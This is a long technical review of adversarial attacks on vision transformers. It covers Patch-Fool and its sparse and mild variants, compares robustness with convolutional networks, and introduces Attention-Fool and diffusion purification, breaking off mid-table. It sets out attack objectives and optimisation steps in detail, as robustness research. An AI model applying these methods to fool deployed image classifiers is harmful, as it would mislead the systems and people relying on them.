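# Adversarial patches against vision transformers, and diffusion purification as a defence

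## Background on vision transformers, adversarial examples and diffusion models

A vision transformer is a neural network that classifies an image by cutting it into a grid of equal squares and passing information between all of them at once. Like other image classifiers, it is vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which are deliberate changes to the input that make the network return a wrong label. Some attacks spread a faint change over the whole image, while an adversarial patch is a strong change confined to one small region. One defence, diffusion purification, adds random noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model before the classifier runs, in the hope that this also removes the attacker's changes.

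DeiT-S, a vision transformer with about 22 million parameters, divides a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels. An attacker can change the label of a correctly classified photograph by replacing the 256 pixels in one square with computed values that look like noise from a faulty sensor, leaving the other 195 squares unchanged. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Patch-Fool* that this works on most photographs. The way the network combines its squares explains how half a percent of the input can outweigh the rest.

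### How a vision transformer processes an image

Transformers were first developed for language processing, where the input is a sequence of words. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied the same architecture to images with as few modifications as possible, treating squares of the image as words. An image of height H and width W, cut into squares of side P, gives N = HW/P² squares. For example, a 224 × 224 image cut into squares of side 16 gives 14 × 14 = 196 squares.

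The literature uses the word "patch" both for these squares and for the region that an attacker alters. A *grid patch* is one of the fixed squares into which the transformer cuts every image. An *adversarial patch* is a small region whose pixels an attacker sets freely to cause an error. It can have any size or shape and need not line up with the grid, so an adversarial patch of 16 × 16 pixels can overlap as many as four grid patches.

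Each grid patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, one per pixel and colour channel. The network multiplies them by a learned matrix to obtain a *token*, the vector that represents that grid patch. It then adds a learned position vector to each token, which would otherwise carry no information about where the grid patch was in the image. It also puts an extra *class token*, which corresponds to no part of the image, at the front of the sequence, bringing the total to 197 tokens. The class token takes in information from the other tokens, and the network computes the label from its final state.

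A stack of layers then updates the tokens, 12 layers in the base-size model. The main operation in each layer is self-attention. From every token the layer computes three vectors, each with its own learned matrix: a query q, a key k and a value v. The dot product of token i's query with token j's key determines how much of token j's value flows into token i. In the form given by *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, with all queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V:

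Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. For a single pair of tokens the formula reads:

Aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

The scaled dot product qᵢ·kⱼ / √d is the *attention logit*. A softmax over j turns the logits into *attention weights* Aᵢⱼ, and the new content of token i is the sum of all values vⱼ, each multiplied by Aᵢⱼ. The weights for each query add up to 1, so when one token gets more attention, the others together get less.

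The exponential magnifies differences between logits. If all 197 logits for a query are equal, each token gets about 0.5% of the attention. Raising one logit by 5 increases that token's share to about 43%, and raising it by 10 increases the share to about 99%, so the values of the other 196 tokens contribute very little. *STRAP-ViT* (2026), a proposed defence, describes attention hijack as an attacker inflating the weights in one token's column of A, which increases that token's influence on the class token.

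Attention divides the dot products by √d because they tend to grow with d, and large ones push the softmax into a range where its gradients are close to zero.

Each layer runs several such computations, called heads, in parallel. The base model has 12 heads with d = 64. The layer joins their outputs, multiplies them by another learned matrix and adds the result to its input tokens. A small two-layer network then processes each token separately, and the layer adds the output to that token. After the last layer, a linear classifier turns the class token into a score for each possible label.

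A convolutional neural network (CNN), the standard image classifier before 2020, uses filters that combine each point only with its near neighbours. Distant parts of an image interact only after many layers have widened the area that each unit covers. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some attention heads in a trained transformer attend to most of the image even in the lowest layers, while others stay local. A CNN has the two-dimensional layout of images built into every layer, but a transformer must learn nearly all spatial relations from examples, so it overtook the best CNNs only after training on 14 million to 300 million images. An attacker who changes one corner of an image can affect every token of a transformer after a single layer.

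### Adversarial examples and projected gradient descent

Adversarial examples are older than vision transformers. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, computed barely perceptible changes that made classifiers misclassify images, and found that the same change could fool a second network trained on different data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that this happens because the networks behave too much like linear functions, whereas earlier explanations had pointed to overfitting or nonlinearity. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. If the output is roughly a weighted sum of them, an attacker can shift each number slightly in the direction of its weight's sign, and these small shifts add up to a large change in the output.

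That account suggests a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The attacker computes the gradient of the loss (the measure of the network's error) with respect to every pixel value, keeps only the signs, and moves each value by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test of robustness:

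xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sgn(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

L is the loss for the image xₜ with true label y, θ denotes the network's parameters and α is the step size. The projection Π returns the image to the allowed set if a step moves it outside. For an attack with an *ℓ∞ budget* of ε, the allowed set contains every image in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε, and the projection clips each value back into that range. Budgets are usually given as fractions of 255 because image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 permits a change of up to eight grey levels.

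To test how close PGD comes to the worst image in the allowed set, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended in different places but with similar final losses, which led them to conjecture that no gradient-based attack would do much better. This assumes that the gradients are informative. A defence can make gradients vanish or turn them into noise, and PGD then fails even though harmful images still exist nearby. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, partly guards against this. It combines two variants of PGD and another gradient-based method with Square Attack, which only queries the model and uses no gradients. Researchers usually report the result of such a test as *robust accuracy*, the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under attack.

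The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples throughout training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. Mądry and colleagues used it to reach 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, against the strongest attacks they tried. The network is trained to resist only the perturbations that the developer chose to allow during training.

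### Small changes everywhere, or any change in one place

An ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change all 150,528 values, but each only slightly, by about 3% of its range at 8/255. A patch attack confines the changes to a small region but does not limit their size. In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) define this formally. The attacker chooses a small image p with values anywhere between 0 and 1, and a function pastes p over the original at a location L. An adversarial patch that covers exactly one grid patch changes 768 values, about 0.5% of the total. PGD needs little adjustment for this. Any value between 0 and 1 lies within 0.5 of mid-grey, so the attack is an ordinary ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.5 around a grey square, restricted to the pixels of the patch.

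The adversarial patch goes back to Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*. *PatchCleanser* (2021), a later defence paper, credits them with introducing the attack, and mentions a concurrent one, LaVAN, that worked on digital images only. Others had already fooled face recognition with printed spectacle frames and altered stop signs with stickers, but those attacks each belonged to a particular face or object. Brown and colleagues wanted a sticker that would work in any scene. They searched for the patch p̂ that maximises an average:

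p̂ = arg maxₚ E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

The operator A applies a transformation t (a rotation or a change of scale) to the patch and pastes it into image x at location l. The label the attacker wants is ŷ. The average E is taken over random images, locations and transformations, so the patch cannot depend on any one background or viewing angle. This averaging is a variant of expectation over transformation (EOT), which attackers later also used against defences with random components.

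In a demonstration by Brown and colleagues, VGG16, a convolutional network, labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With a printed sticker beside the banana, it gave the label "toaster" with 99% confidence. Brown and colleagues also trained patches digitally against five convolutional networks, jointly or individually, and tested each patch size on 400 images at random positions. A patch trained on four of the networks also worked on the fifth, and all the trained patches were far more effective than a pasted photograph of a real toaster. Patches transferred less well to a third-party phone app, where they had to fill a large part of the picture.

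They suggested that a classifier, which must give one label to a scene with many objects, learns to pick out the most salient one, and that the optimised patch is more salient than any real object. Whether or not this explanation is right, their warning about defences was sound. A network trained to resist changes of a few grey levels has not been trained on images with a region where every pixel may take any value, and an attacker doesn't need to hide the patch when nobody inspects the images.

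### Why early studies judged transformers more robust

All the networks in these patch experiments were convolutional. Researchers first tested vision transformers with the usual ℓ∞ attacks, and the results looked encouraging. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) compared them with ResNets, a common family of convolutional networks, using a budget of one grey level and eight PGD steps of an eighth of a level each. Among models trained only on ImageNet, the standard collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs, the transformers were more robust than ResNets of equal size. With more training data, the ranking depended on the attack. At an intermediate amount, ResNets resisted FGSM better, while transformers resisted PGD better. Unlike those computed for ResNets, the perturbations computed for transformers followed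 the borders of the grid patches, and they rarely fooled ResNets.

Shao, Shi and colleagues reported a wider gap in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021). Under AutoAttack with a budget of 0.001 (on a scale from 0 to 1), a small vision transformer kept 48.1% robust accuracy and a version of ResNet-50 kept 13.2%. They attributed the gap to spatial frequency. To test this, they computed PGD perturbations, kept only the high frequencies (fine detail that changes from one pixel to the next) or only the low frequencies (broad gradations), and added the result to the images. At a radius of 0.01, high-frequency perturbations cut the ResNet's accuracy to 3.3%, but the base-size transformer's only to 33.4%. With low-frequency perturbations, the ResNet was slightly ahead, at 59.0% to 55.8%. On this account, convolutional networks learn to rely more than transformers do on edges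 and fine lines, which a faint perturbation easily disturbs.

A second explanation was that attention lets every token draw on the whole image, so small local disturbances should matter less. Consistent with this, Fu and colleagues observed that a PGD attack with a budget of 0.003 left the attention maps of DeiT-S almost unchanged.

A perturbation budget of 0.001 allows a change of a quarter of one grey level, which is too small to survive rounding when the image is saved as an ordinary file. At 0.01, about two and a half grey levels, the accuracy of every model that Shao and colleagues tested fell to roughly zero under AutoAttack. They had therefore measured a difference in how quickly undefended networks fail as the budget grows.

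Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, raised another objection, that earlier studies had compared large transformers with small convolutional networks and trained them by different recipes. They compared DeiT-S with ResNet-50, which has a similar number of parameters, trained both for 100 epochs, and obtained nearly equal accuracy on clean images (76.8% and 76.9%). The two models' robust accuracies were as follows.

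| Test | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, budget 0.001, ordinary training | 17.8% | 22.1% |
| AutoAttack, budget 4/255, ordinary training | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AutoAttack, budget 4/255, adversarial training | 26.4% | 35.5% |
| The same, after giving ResNet-50 the transformer's activation function | 35.5% | 35.5% |
| Texture patches, ordinary training | 19.7% | 47.7% |
| Texture patches, after training ResNet-50 with stronger data augmentation | 52.4% | 47.7% |

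Replacing only the activation function closed the whole gap under adversarial training. In the patch test, the attacker pasted four optimised textures over at most 10% of the image. Most of the transformer's lead in this test came from CutMix, a training technique that was used by default for DeiT-S but not for ResNet-50. CutMix pastes pieces of one training image into another, so the network trains on images that contain foreign rectangles.

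Shao and colleagues defended their procedure by arguing that a common recipe can handicap some models, and that each should keep the settings its designers had tuned. That is reasonable for choosing among published models, but the matched comparison is stronger evidence about the architecture. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review of transformer failures, likewise concludes that early claims often rested on unfair comparisons. Transformers kept one advantage in the matched comparison, which was that they coped better with unusual but natural images. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021) found them ahead on six ImageNet datasets, and Bai and colleagues confirmed a lead on three such tests without extra training data.

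Later work has also narrowed the frequency explanation. Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, attacked chosen frequency components and found that transformers' reliance on low frequencies and on phase (roughly, where the patterns in an image sit) can make them more vulnerable than CNNs. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) found on CIFAR-10 that attacks on transformers work mainly through low and middle frequencies. Transformers do resist fine-grained noise, but an attacker can target other frequencies instead. A patch attacker can paint any pattern inside the region, and so is not limited to fine-grained noise.

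These comparisons also did not test attention very hard. Bai and colleagues used texture patches from a method that predates vision transformers and was not designed to attract attention weights. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) similarly criticises such studies for comparing performance without analysing the role of attention in adversarial training.

### Diffusion models and attackers who know the defence

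A diffusion model is a generative model that produces new images resembling its training data. The forward process gradually adds random noise to an image until only noise is left, and it requires no learning. The reverse process removes noise using a trained neural network. Given a noisy image and its noise level, the network estimates the direction in which to change the pixel values to make the image more probable under the distribution of training images with that much noise added. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and applies many small denoising steps. In the common version, each step also adds a little fresh noise, so two runs from the same starting point produce different images.

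A defender can start the denoising process partway, from an image with some noise added. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds noise to an image, removes it with a diffusion model, and passes the result to an unmodified classifier. The diffusion model trains on clean images and needs no information about the classifier or the attack. This is an advantage over adversarial training, which has to fix a type of attack in advance.

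Whether such a defence works depends on what the attacker knows. In a *white-box attack*, such as PGD in its usual form, the attacker can read the model's weights and compute its gradients. In a *black-box attack*, the attacker can only query the model, or prepares the image on a different model and hopes that it transfers. The term "white-box" becomes ambiguous once a purifier is added in front of the classifier. An attacker with full access to the classifier may compute a perturbation against it while ignoring the purifier. A good result against that attacker means little, because the perturbation was never built to survive denoising. An *adaptive attack* assumes full knowledge of the defence and targets the purifier and classifier together. It needs gradients through the classifier and every denoising step, and it must find a perturbation that still works when the purifier's random noise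 differs on the next run.

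## Patch-Fool, an attack on one grid patch

Patch-Fool is a white-box attack that rewrites a single grid patch. Fu and colleagues designed it to find out whether vision transformers are robust in general or only against the attacks already tried on them. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) had found transformers more robust than CNNs whenever the attack limited the overall size of the change, and this was the usual view at the time. Fu and colleagues first confirmed it with official model weights. Under 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.001, robust accuracy was 53.7% for DeiT-S and 35.0% for ResNet-50. It was 38.8% for Swin-T, a transformer of similar size to DeiT-S in which tokens attend only to others nearby. They concluded that attention across the whole image protects a network, at least against the existing attacks.

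Those attacks spread a faint change over every token. Fu and colleagues expected that strongly changing one token would do more harm, an idea they took from language-model attacks that replace single words with synonyms. An image attacker has more freedom, because the new grid patch doesn't have to mean anything.

### The algorithm

Let X be the image as a list of n grid patches, with true label y. The attacker wants to

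maximise C(X + 1ₚ ⊙ E, y) over p and E

C is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true label. E is an array of changes, one for every pixel value in the image. The vector 1ₚ has a 1 in place p and 0 everywhere else, so multiplying by it cancels all changes outside grid patch p. The changes inside that patch have no size limit.

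An exact solution would require a separate optimisation for each of the 196 positions. Patch-Fool instead picks the position p in advance, using the attention weights that the network computes for the clean image. For each token j it calculates a score at layer l:

sⱼ(l) = Σₕ Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ(l, h)

Aᵢⱼ(l, h) is the attention weight that query i gives to token j in head h of layer l, so the score is the total attention that token j receives in that layer. In DeiT-B, which has 12 heads, the average score is 12. Patch-Fool attacks the grid patch with the highest score at layer 5. If the attacker may change several grid patches, it also attacks those with the next highest scores.

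On DeiT-B, Patch-Fool was more effective when it chose the grid patch by attention scores from an early layer. Selection by any one of layers 1 to 6 left between 21.0% and 24.0% robust accuracy, while selection by any one of layers 7 to 12 left between 27.5% and 28.1%. Random selection left 24.8%, so using late-layer attention made the attack weaker than choosing a position at random. Fu and colleagues suggest that by the late layers each token contains so much information from other tokens that its score no longer describes the grid patch it started from.

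With p fixed, the same score becomes part of the quantity to maximise:

L = C + α Σₗ sₚ(l), with α = 0.002

The first term increases as the network loses confidence in the true label. The second increases with the total attention the attacked token draws across all layers, because more attention should help the token's content reach the other tokens.

A change that increases one term can reduce the other. Patch-Fool handles such conflicts with PCGrad, a method from multi-task learning, where one network trains on several objectives at once. Write g for the gradient of C with respect to E, and aₗ for the gradient of the attention score at layer l. The update direction is

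δ = g + α Σₗ (aₗ − βₗ g)

where βₗ = 0 if aₗ·g > 0, and βₗ = (aₗ·g) / ‖g‖² otherwise

If the two gradients agree (their dot product is positive), the method adds aₗ unchanged. If they conflict, it removes the part of aₗ that points against g, but it never changes g itself. For example, if g = (1, 0), α = 1 and one layer has aₗ = (−3, 4), the plain sum is (−2, 4), and a step in that direction would reduce the cross-entropy. Here βₗ = −3, so the corrected attention gradient is (0, 4) and the update direction is (1, 4), which still increases the cross-entropy as fast as g alone.

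The last step updates the pixels:

E ← E + η · Adam(δ)

Adam is a standard optimiser that uses running averages of each gradient component and of its square to even out the step sizes across pixels. The step size η starts at 0.2 and shrinks by 5% every 10 steps, and the attack stops after 250 steps. The attack runs separately for each image, so it doesn't produce a reusable sticker like the one that Brown and colleagues printed.

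### Results against transformers and convolutional networks

Fu and colleagues drew 2,500 images at random from the ImageNet validation set. They attacked three sizes of DeiT and compared each with a ResNet that they judged to be of similar complexity. A ResNet has no attention weights, so they chose the region with the highest saliency (average gradient per pixel) and maximised only the cross-entropy. They also tried random patch positions on both kinds of model.

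The table gives robust accuracy with one or two altered patches. To compare positions fairly, Fu and colleagues used only the cross-entropy loss for all the figures, including those for the transformers.

| Model | One patch, random position | One patch, highest saliency | One patch, most attention | Two patches, highest saliency (ResNet) or most attention (DeiT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 5.21% | 6.49% | 4.01% | 0.12% |
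| ResNet-18 | 20.43% | 12.66% | n/a | 2.60% |
| DeiT-S | 7.41% | 11.70% | 6.25% | 0.20% |
| ResNet-50 | 31.57% | 24.00% | n/a | 6.65% |
| DeiT-B | 24.76% | 24.67% | 22.12% | 1.32% |
| ResNet-152 | 32.09% | 22.64% | n/a | 7.41% |

With one patch changed, DeiT-S keeps 6.25% accuracy and ResNet-50 keeps 24.00%, although DeiT-S was well ahead under PGD. The ranking also reverses for the smallest pair. The largest pair, DeiT-B and ResNet-152, differ by only half a percentage point (13 of 2,500 images), which is within sampling error. The difference between them is clear when two patches, about 1% of the image, are changed.

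Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent, so small differences between its tables deserve little weight. Selection by layer 5 on DeiT-B gives 22.12% in one table and 21.03% in another. The text gives the gap between DeiT-S and ResNet-50 as 16.31 points, but the figures above give 17.75. Neither discrepancy affects the ranking of the two smaller pairs.

Patch position matters more for convolutional networks than for transformers. Moving the patch from a random position to the most salient one lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by 7.6 points. For DeiT-S, the best selection method lowers accuracy by only 1.2 points more than a random position does, and selecting by saliency is less effective than selecting at random. This is consistent with attention linking distant patches in a transformer's first layers.

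Fu and colleagues used official weights, so the two families had different training recipes, a problem that also affected the early comparisons under ℓ∞ attacks. This difference probably does not explain the reversal. The usual DeiT recipe helped against patches in tests by Bai and colleagues, so it should have favoured the transformers here.

*Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Joshi, Jagatap and Hegde, 2021) gives independent support from an earlier attack. The attack ranked the grid patches by gradient size, then changed the top one by gradient ascent on the ordinary loss, with no attention term. On 300 ImageNet images, a vision transformer kept 13.62% robust accuracy and DeiT 17.27%, against 19.90% for ResNet-50 and 49.50% for ResNet-101. With so few images, the difference between DeiT and ResNet-50 could be due to chance, but ResNet-101 was far more robust than both transformers.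 The results may even understate the transformers' vulnerability, because saliency picked positions poorly on DeiT-S.

Joshi and colleagues also tested MLP-Mixer, a network that cuts the image into squares as a transformer does but combines them with fixed learned weights instead of attention. It kept 26.91%. Cutting the image into squares is therefore probably not the whole reason for the transformers' weakness, but the evidence isn't conclusive because it compares single models with different training.

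The ranking still depends on how an attacker makes the patch. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), adversarial patches succeeded against the transformer ViT-B/16 on only 0.71% of images, compared with 58% for SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network. Yet *STRAP-ViT* reports that an undefended transformer of the same type kept only 3.6% accuracy on ImageNet against a 40 × 40 pixel patch made by the method of Brown and colleagues, and 1.2% against a 50 × 50 patch. The architecture is the same, so the difference most likely comes from how the patches were computed and for which model. A low success rate for one set of patches is therefore weak evidence of what an attacker could achieve by optimising against the transformer itself.

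### How much the attention terms contribute

Patch-Fool uses attention to choose the patch's position and as part of the loss. Fu and colleagues tested both uses on DeiT-B, changing one patch.

| Attack on DeiT-B | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 81.90% |
| Random position, cross-entropy only | 24.76% |
| Position chosen by attention, cross-entropy only | 22.12% |
| The same position, with the attention loss and conflict removal | 18.95% |
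| The same position, with the attention loss but no conflict removal | 63.46% |

An attacker who picks a grid patch at random and maximises the ordinary loss removes 57 of the 63 points that the full attack does. Using attention to choose the patch adds 2.6 points, and the attention loss adds another 3.2. About nine tenths of the damage therefore comes from unrestricted control of one grid patch rather than from the use of attention.

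Adding the two losses without removing conflicts between them makes the attack much weaker than leaving out the attention loss. Fu and colleagues attribute this to poor convergence, which the sizes of the two terms may explain. DeiT-B has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and 197 queries per head. If every query gave all its attention to the attacked token, the scores would sum to 12 × 12 × 197 = 28,368, and multiplying by α gives about 57. For an average token the same term is about 0.3. The cross-entropy is only about 10 even when the network gives the true label a probability of 0.005%. The optimiser can therefore raise the total greatly by drawing attention to the patch, even if the patch's content does little to change the label. A larger area partly makes up for this, since the plain sum leaves 16.11% accuracy with two patches and only 0.10% with four.

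These figures measure what two attention terms add, not how much of the damage passes through attention, because a patch optimised on cross-entropy alone may also change the attention weights. Fu and colleagues show that Patch-Fool visibly changes attention maps that PGD left almost intact, but they are comparing an unlimited change with a very faint one. Comparing maps for patches made with and without the attention loss would have been more informative about the mechanism.

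The small gain from the attention loss may also reflect how Fu and colleagues defined it. The loss acts on attention weights after the softmax, where Lovisotto and colleagues argue that gradients are often too small to guide the attack. The tests of the loss cover only one model, but Fu and colleagues released code with separate switches for the loss, the selection method and the guiding layer, so others can repeat the tests on more models.

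### Changing fewer pixels, or changing them less

The full Patch-Fool attack can change every pixel in the grid patch by any amount. Fu and colleagues built two variants, one that limits how many pixels change and one that limits how much each pixel changes.

*Sparse Patch-Fool* limits the number of altered pixels to k. It adds a mask M of zeros and ones to the objective:

maximise C(X + 1ₚ ⊙ (M ∘ E), y), where M contains at most k ones

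M ∘ E multiplies the two arrays element by element, so the attack changes only the pixels where M is 1. The attack learns which pixels to change and their values at the same time, but a mask of zeros and ones has no useful gradient. It therefore keeps a continuous score for every candidate pixel, sets the mask to 1 at the k highest scores and 0 elsewhere, and updates all the scores as though this rounding had not taken place (straight-through estimation).

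The next table gives robust accuracy when all the altered pixels lie in one grid patch of 256.

| Pixels changed (approx.) | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 | DeiT-B | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 68.99% | 57.01% | 72.96% | 58.57% |
| 50 | 59.74% | 48.96% | 65.26% | 48.12% |
| 150 | 26.84% | 30.69% | 41.23% | 29.89% |
| 200 | 16.63% | 26.52% | 32.13% | 25.12% |
| 250 | 7.89% | 24.00% | 24.24% | 21.75% |

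DeiT-S starts 12 points ahead of ResNet-50 in accuracy but falls behind once the attacker can change somewhere between 50 and 150 pixels. DeiT-B also loses accuracy faster than ResNet-152, but it stays slightly ahead even when the attacker can change nearly all of one patch. It falls behind when the attacker can spread about 250 changed pixels over four patches (7.33% to ResNet-152's 8.09%) or eight (2.40% to 3.93%). When the attacker can change every pixel of a single patch, DeiT-B trails by half a point under the cross-entropy loss alone and by 3.7 points with the attention loss added. So for the largest models and one patch, the ranking depends on the details of the attack.

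Fu and colleagues then kept the total at about 250 pixels and let the attack spread them over more grid patches. ResNet-50's robust accuracy fell from 24.00% with one patch to 1.24% with 16 patches and 0.16% with no restriction on position. DeiT-S fell from 7.89% with one patch to 1.44% with 16, then rose slightly to 3.57% with no restriction. Both accuracies are near zero by then, so the difference between them means little. The difference is clearer with about 150 pixels placed anywhere in the image, where DeiT-S keeps 14.02% and ResNet-50 0.76%. Fu and colleagues call the number of altered pixels per grid patch the *perturbation density*, and conclude that transformers do worse than convolutional networks when it is high and better when it is low.

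Joshi and colleagues partly agree with Fu and colleagues. When they allowed changes in five squares, transformers matched or beat ResNets when the squares were smaller than a grid patch, but did worse once the squares approached its full size. They found the opposite of Fu and colleagues' result for scattered pixels. With changes allowed to 256 pixels anywhere in the image, DeiT had 4.65% robust accuracy and ResNet-50 had 13.95%.

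Almost all of this disagreement concerns the ResNet. The two papers give similar figures for DeiT under scattered changes, but for ResNet-50 Joshi and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 13.95%, while Fu and colleagues report 0.16%. Joshi and colleagues choose the pixels by the size of their gradients, whereas Sparse Patch-Fool keeps revising its choice during the attack. A weak attack can only overestimate robust accuracy, so the lower figure for ResNet-50 is the better estimate, which supports the ranking that Fu and colleagues found.

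*Mild Patch-Fool* leaves the number of pixels free and limits the size of the change. After every update it clips E to an ℓ∞ budget, or scales E down so that its overall length (the square root of the sum of squared changes) stays below a limit. With an ℓ∞ budget and one grid patch, the robust accuracies are:

| Largest change, in grey levels | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 66.83% | 51.16% |
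| 16 | 60.62% | 43.71% |
| 32 | 45.83% | 35.18% |
| 64 | 30.77% | 29.17% |
| 128 | 14.50% | 24.64% |
| No limit | 6.25% | 24.00% |

As the ℓ∞ limit rises, DeiT-S falls behind ResNet-50 in accuracy between 64 and 128 grey levels, or a quarter and a half of the full range. Beyond that point, removing the limit lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by less than one further percentage point, while DeiT-S's accuracy keeps falling. The order also reverses under a limit on the perturbation's overall length, where DeiT-S leads by 41.23% to 29.21% at a limit of 2 and trails by 9.74% to 24.09% at a limit of 6. With four patches, the reversal under the ℓ∞ limit comes earlier, between 16 and 32 grey levels.

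The single-patch rows are the safest to use. For two patches, the accuracies listed for DeiT-Ti and DeiT-S at 8 grey levels match those at 16 to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error. For four patches, ResNet-50 keeps 0.41% accuracy at 128 grey levels and 1.04% with no limit. Every patch allowed under the 128-level limit is also allowed without it, so the optimiser must have missed some successful patches in the unlimited case.

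Joshi and colleagues again report a different result for faint changes. With five grid patches attacked, accuracy was 6.31% for DeiT and 31.22% for ResNet-50. These results are hard to compare with Mild Patch-Fool because they give the limit on pixel changes as one grey level beside the results but as eight in their description of the method. The finding about density therefore has better support than the one about strength, which comes largely from the experiments of Fu and colleagues.

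Patch-Fool makes a dense, strong change to one patch, with pixel values chosen to cause an error. Fu and colleagues compare their adversarial patches to sensor faults, but the two are similar only in appearance. Gu, Tresp and Qin found in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* that transformers cope with naturally corrupted patches better than convolutional networks do.

### Adversarially trained models and moved patches

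Fu and colleagues also attacked adversarially trained models. They trained the smallest pair of models with a fast version of adversarial training, which computes each training example in a single gradient step, using an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

| Model | Clean images | PGD, budget 2/255 | One patch | Two patches | Four patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti, ordinary training | 72.02% | 0.08% | 4.01% | 0.12% | 0.00% |
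| DeiT-Ti, adversarial training | 66.35% | 41.83% | 22.48% | 6.25% | 0.72% |
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 71.78% | 0.00% | 12.66% | 2.60% | 0.12% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 60.13% | 37.18% | 23.48% | 11.58% | 2.69% |

Adversarial training with small perturbations across the whole image gives some protection against a strong perturbation in one patch. DeiT-Ti gains 18 points against a one-patch attack, compared with 42 against PGD. The benefit fades quickly as the number of attacked patches grows. Raising the perturbation budget used in training from 2/255 to 4/255 added only 2.7 points against a single patch, so raising it further doesn't look promising.

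The adversarially trained transformer is more accurate than the ResNet on clean images and under PGD, but still slightly less accurate under Patch-Fool. The gap with one patch has shrunk to one percentage point, but with two patches ResNet-18 is almost twice as accurate. Fu and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment on larger models or train any model on examples with adversarial patches.

Their last experiment tested whether a perturbation still works when it is moved to another grid patch. They computed one for the central grid patch, added it to each of the other grid patches of the same image in turn, and averaged the results over 128 images. On both DeiT-S and DeiT-B, the perturbation did noticeable harm in neighbouring positions and little in distant ones. Moving it changes both the position vector that the network adds to the token and the original pixels to which the attacker adds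 E, and the experiment does not separate these two effects. It also did not test transfer to another image or another model.

This dependence on position limits Patch-Fool as a practical threat. The attacker needs the model's weights and the exact image, and must be able to edit the file so that the changes line up with the grid. Researchers use the attack mainly to test defences. In *ViTGuard*, Sun, Nwodo and colleagues (2024) included it among nine attacks used to evaluate a detector that hides random parts of an image and reconstructs them with a second network. The detector raises an alarm if the reconstruction's attention maps or class token differ too much from the original's. They left DiffPure out of the comparison because its many denoising steps made it too slow to be practical.

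## Attention-Fool, an attack on attention before the softmax

Patch-Fool's attention loss lowered the robust accuracy of DeiT-B by only 3.2 points more than the ordinary loss did. Lovisotto and colleagues developed a competing attack, Attention-Fool, at about the same time, and their analysis may explain why the gain was so small. A patch can change attention weights a great deal, but the softmax shrinks the gradients an attacker would use to find such a patch. Attention-Fool therefore targets the attention logits, before the softmax.

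### Why ordinary attacks neglect the attention weights

A change to one grid patch can affect the output of an attention head in two ways. The new content of token i is oᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ, so by the product rule a small change in the input produces

∂oᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ ∂vⱼ + Σⱼ (∂Aᵢⱼ) vⱼ

The first sum is the effect of changing the values while the attention weights stay fixed, and the second is the effect of changing the weights while the values stay fixed. Lovisotto and colleagues compared the two in three sizes of the original vision transformer (ViT) and three of DeiT, which has the same architecture but a different training recipe. They took the median ratio of the second sum to the first over all tokens and heads, then averaged it over 100 images. In each of the first eight layers of all six models, the ratio was between 0.027 and 0.080, so the gradient through the attention weights is typically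 about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values.

PGD uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so it would cope well with a gradient that was small overall, but it can lose the attention term's effect when the value term is much larger. If the value term contributes 1 to a pixel's gradient and the attention term contributes −0.05, the sum is positive and the attention term has no influence on the step. An attacker who follows the ordinary loss therefore in effect treats the attention weights as constants.

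The imbalance is smaller near the output. In the twelfth and last layer, the ratio ranges from 0.10 for DeiT-B to 0.47 for ViT-S, so the factor of 20 describes the early and middle layers. A gradient has to pass back through all of those layers to reach the pixels. The ratios are also medians, so they don't show how large the ratio is in the most favourable heads, which may be the ones that matter to an attacker.

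The attention term is small because of the softmax. In the earlier example, a query's 197 logits are all equal. If one key's logit z rises and the others stay the same, that key's weight a grows at the rate ∂a/∂z = a(1 − a).

| Logit relative to the other 196 | Attention weight a | Derivative a(1 − a) |
|---|---|---|
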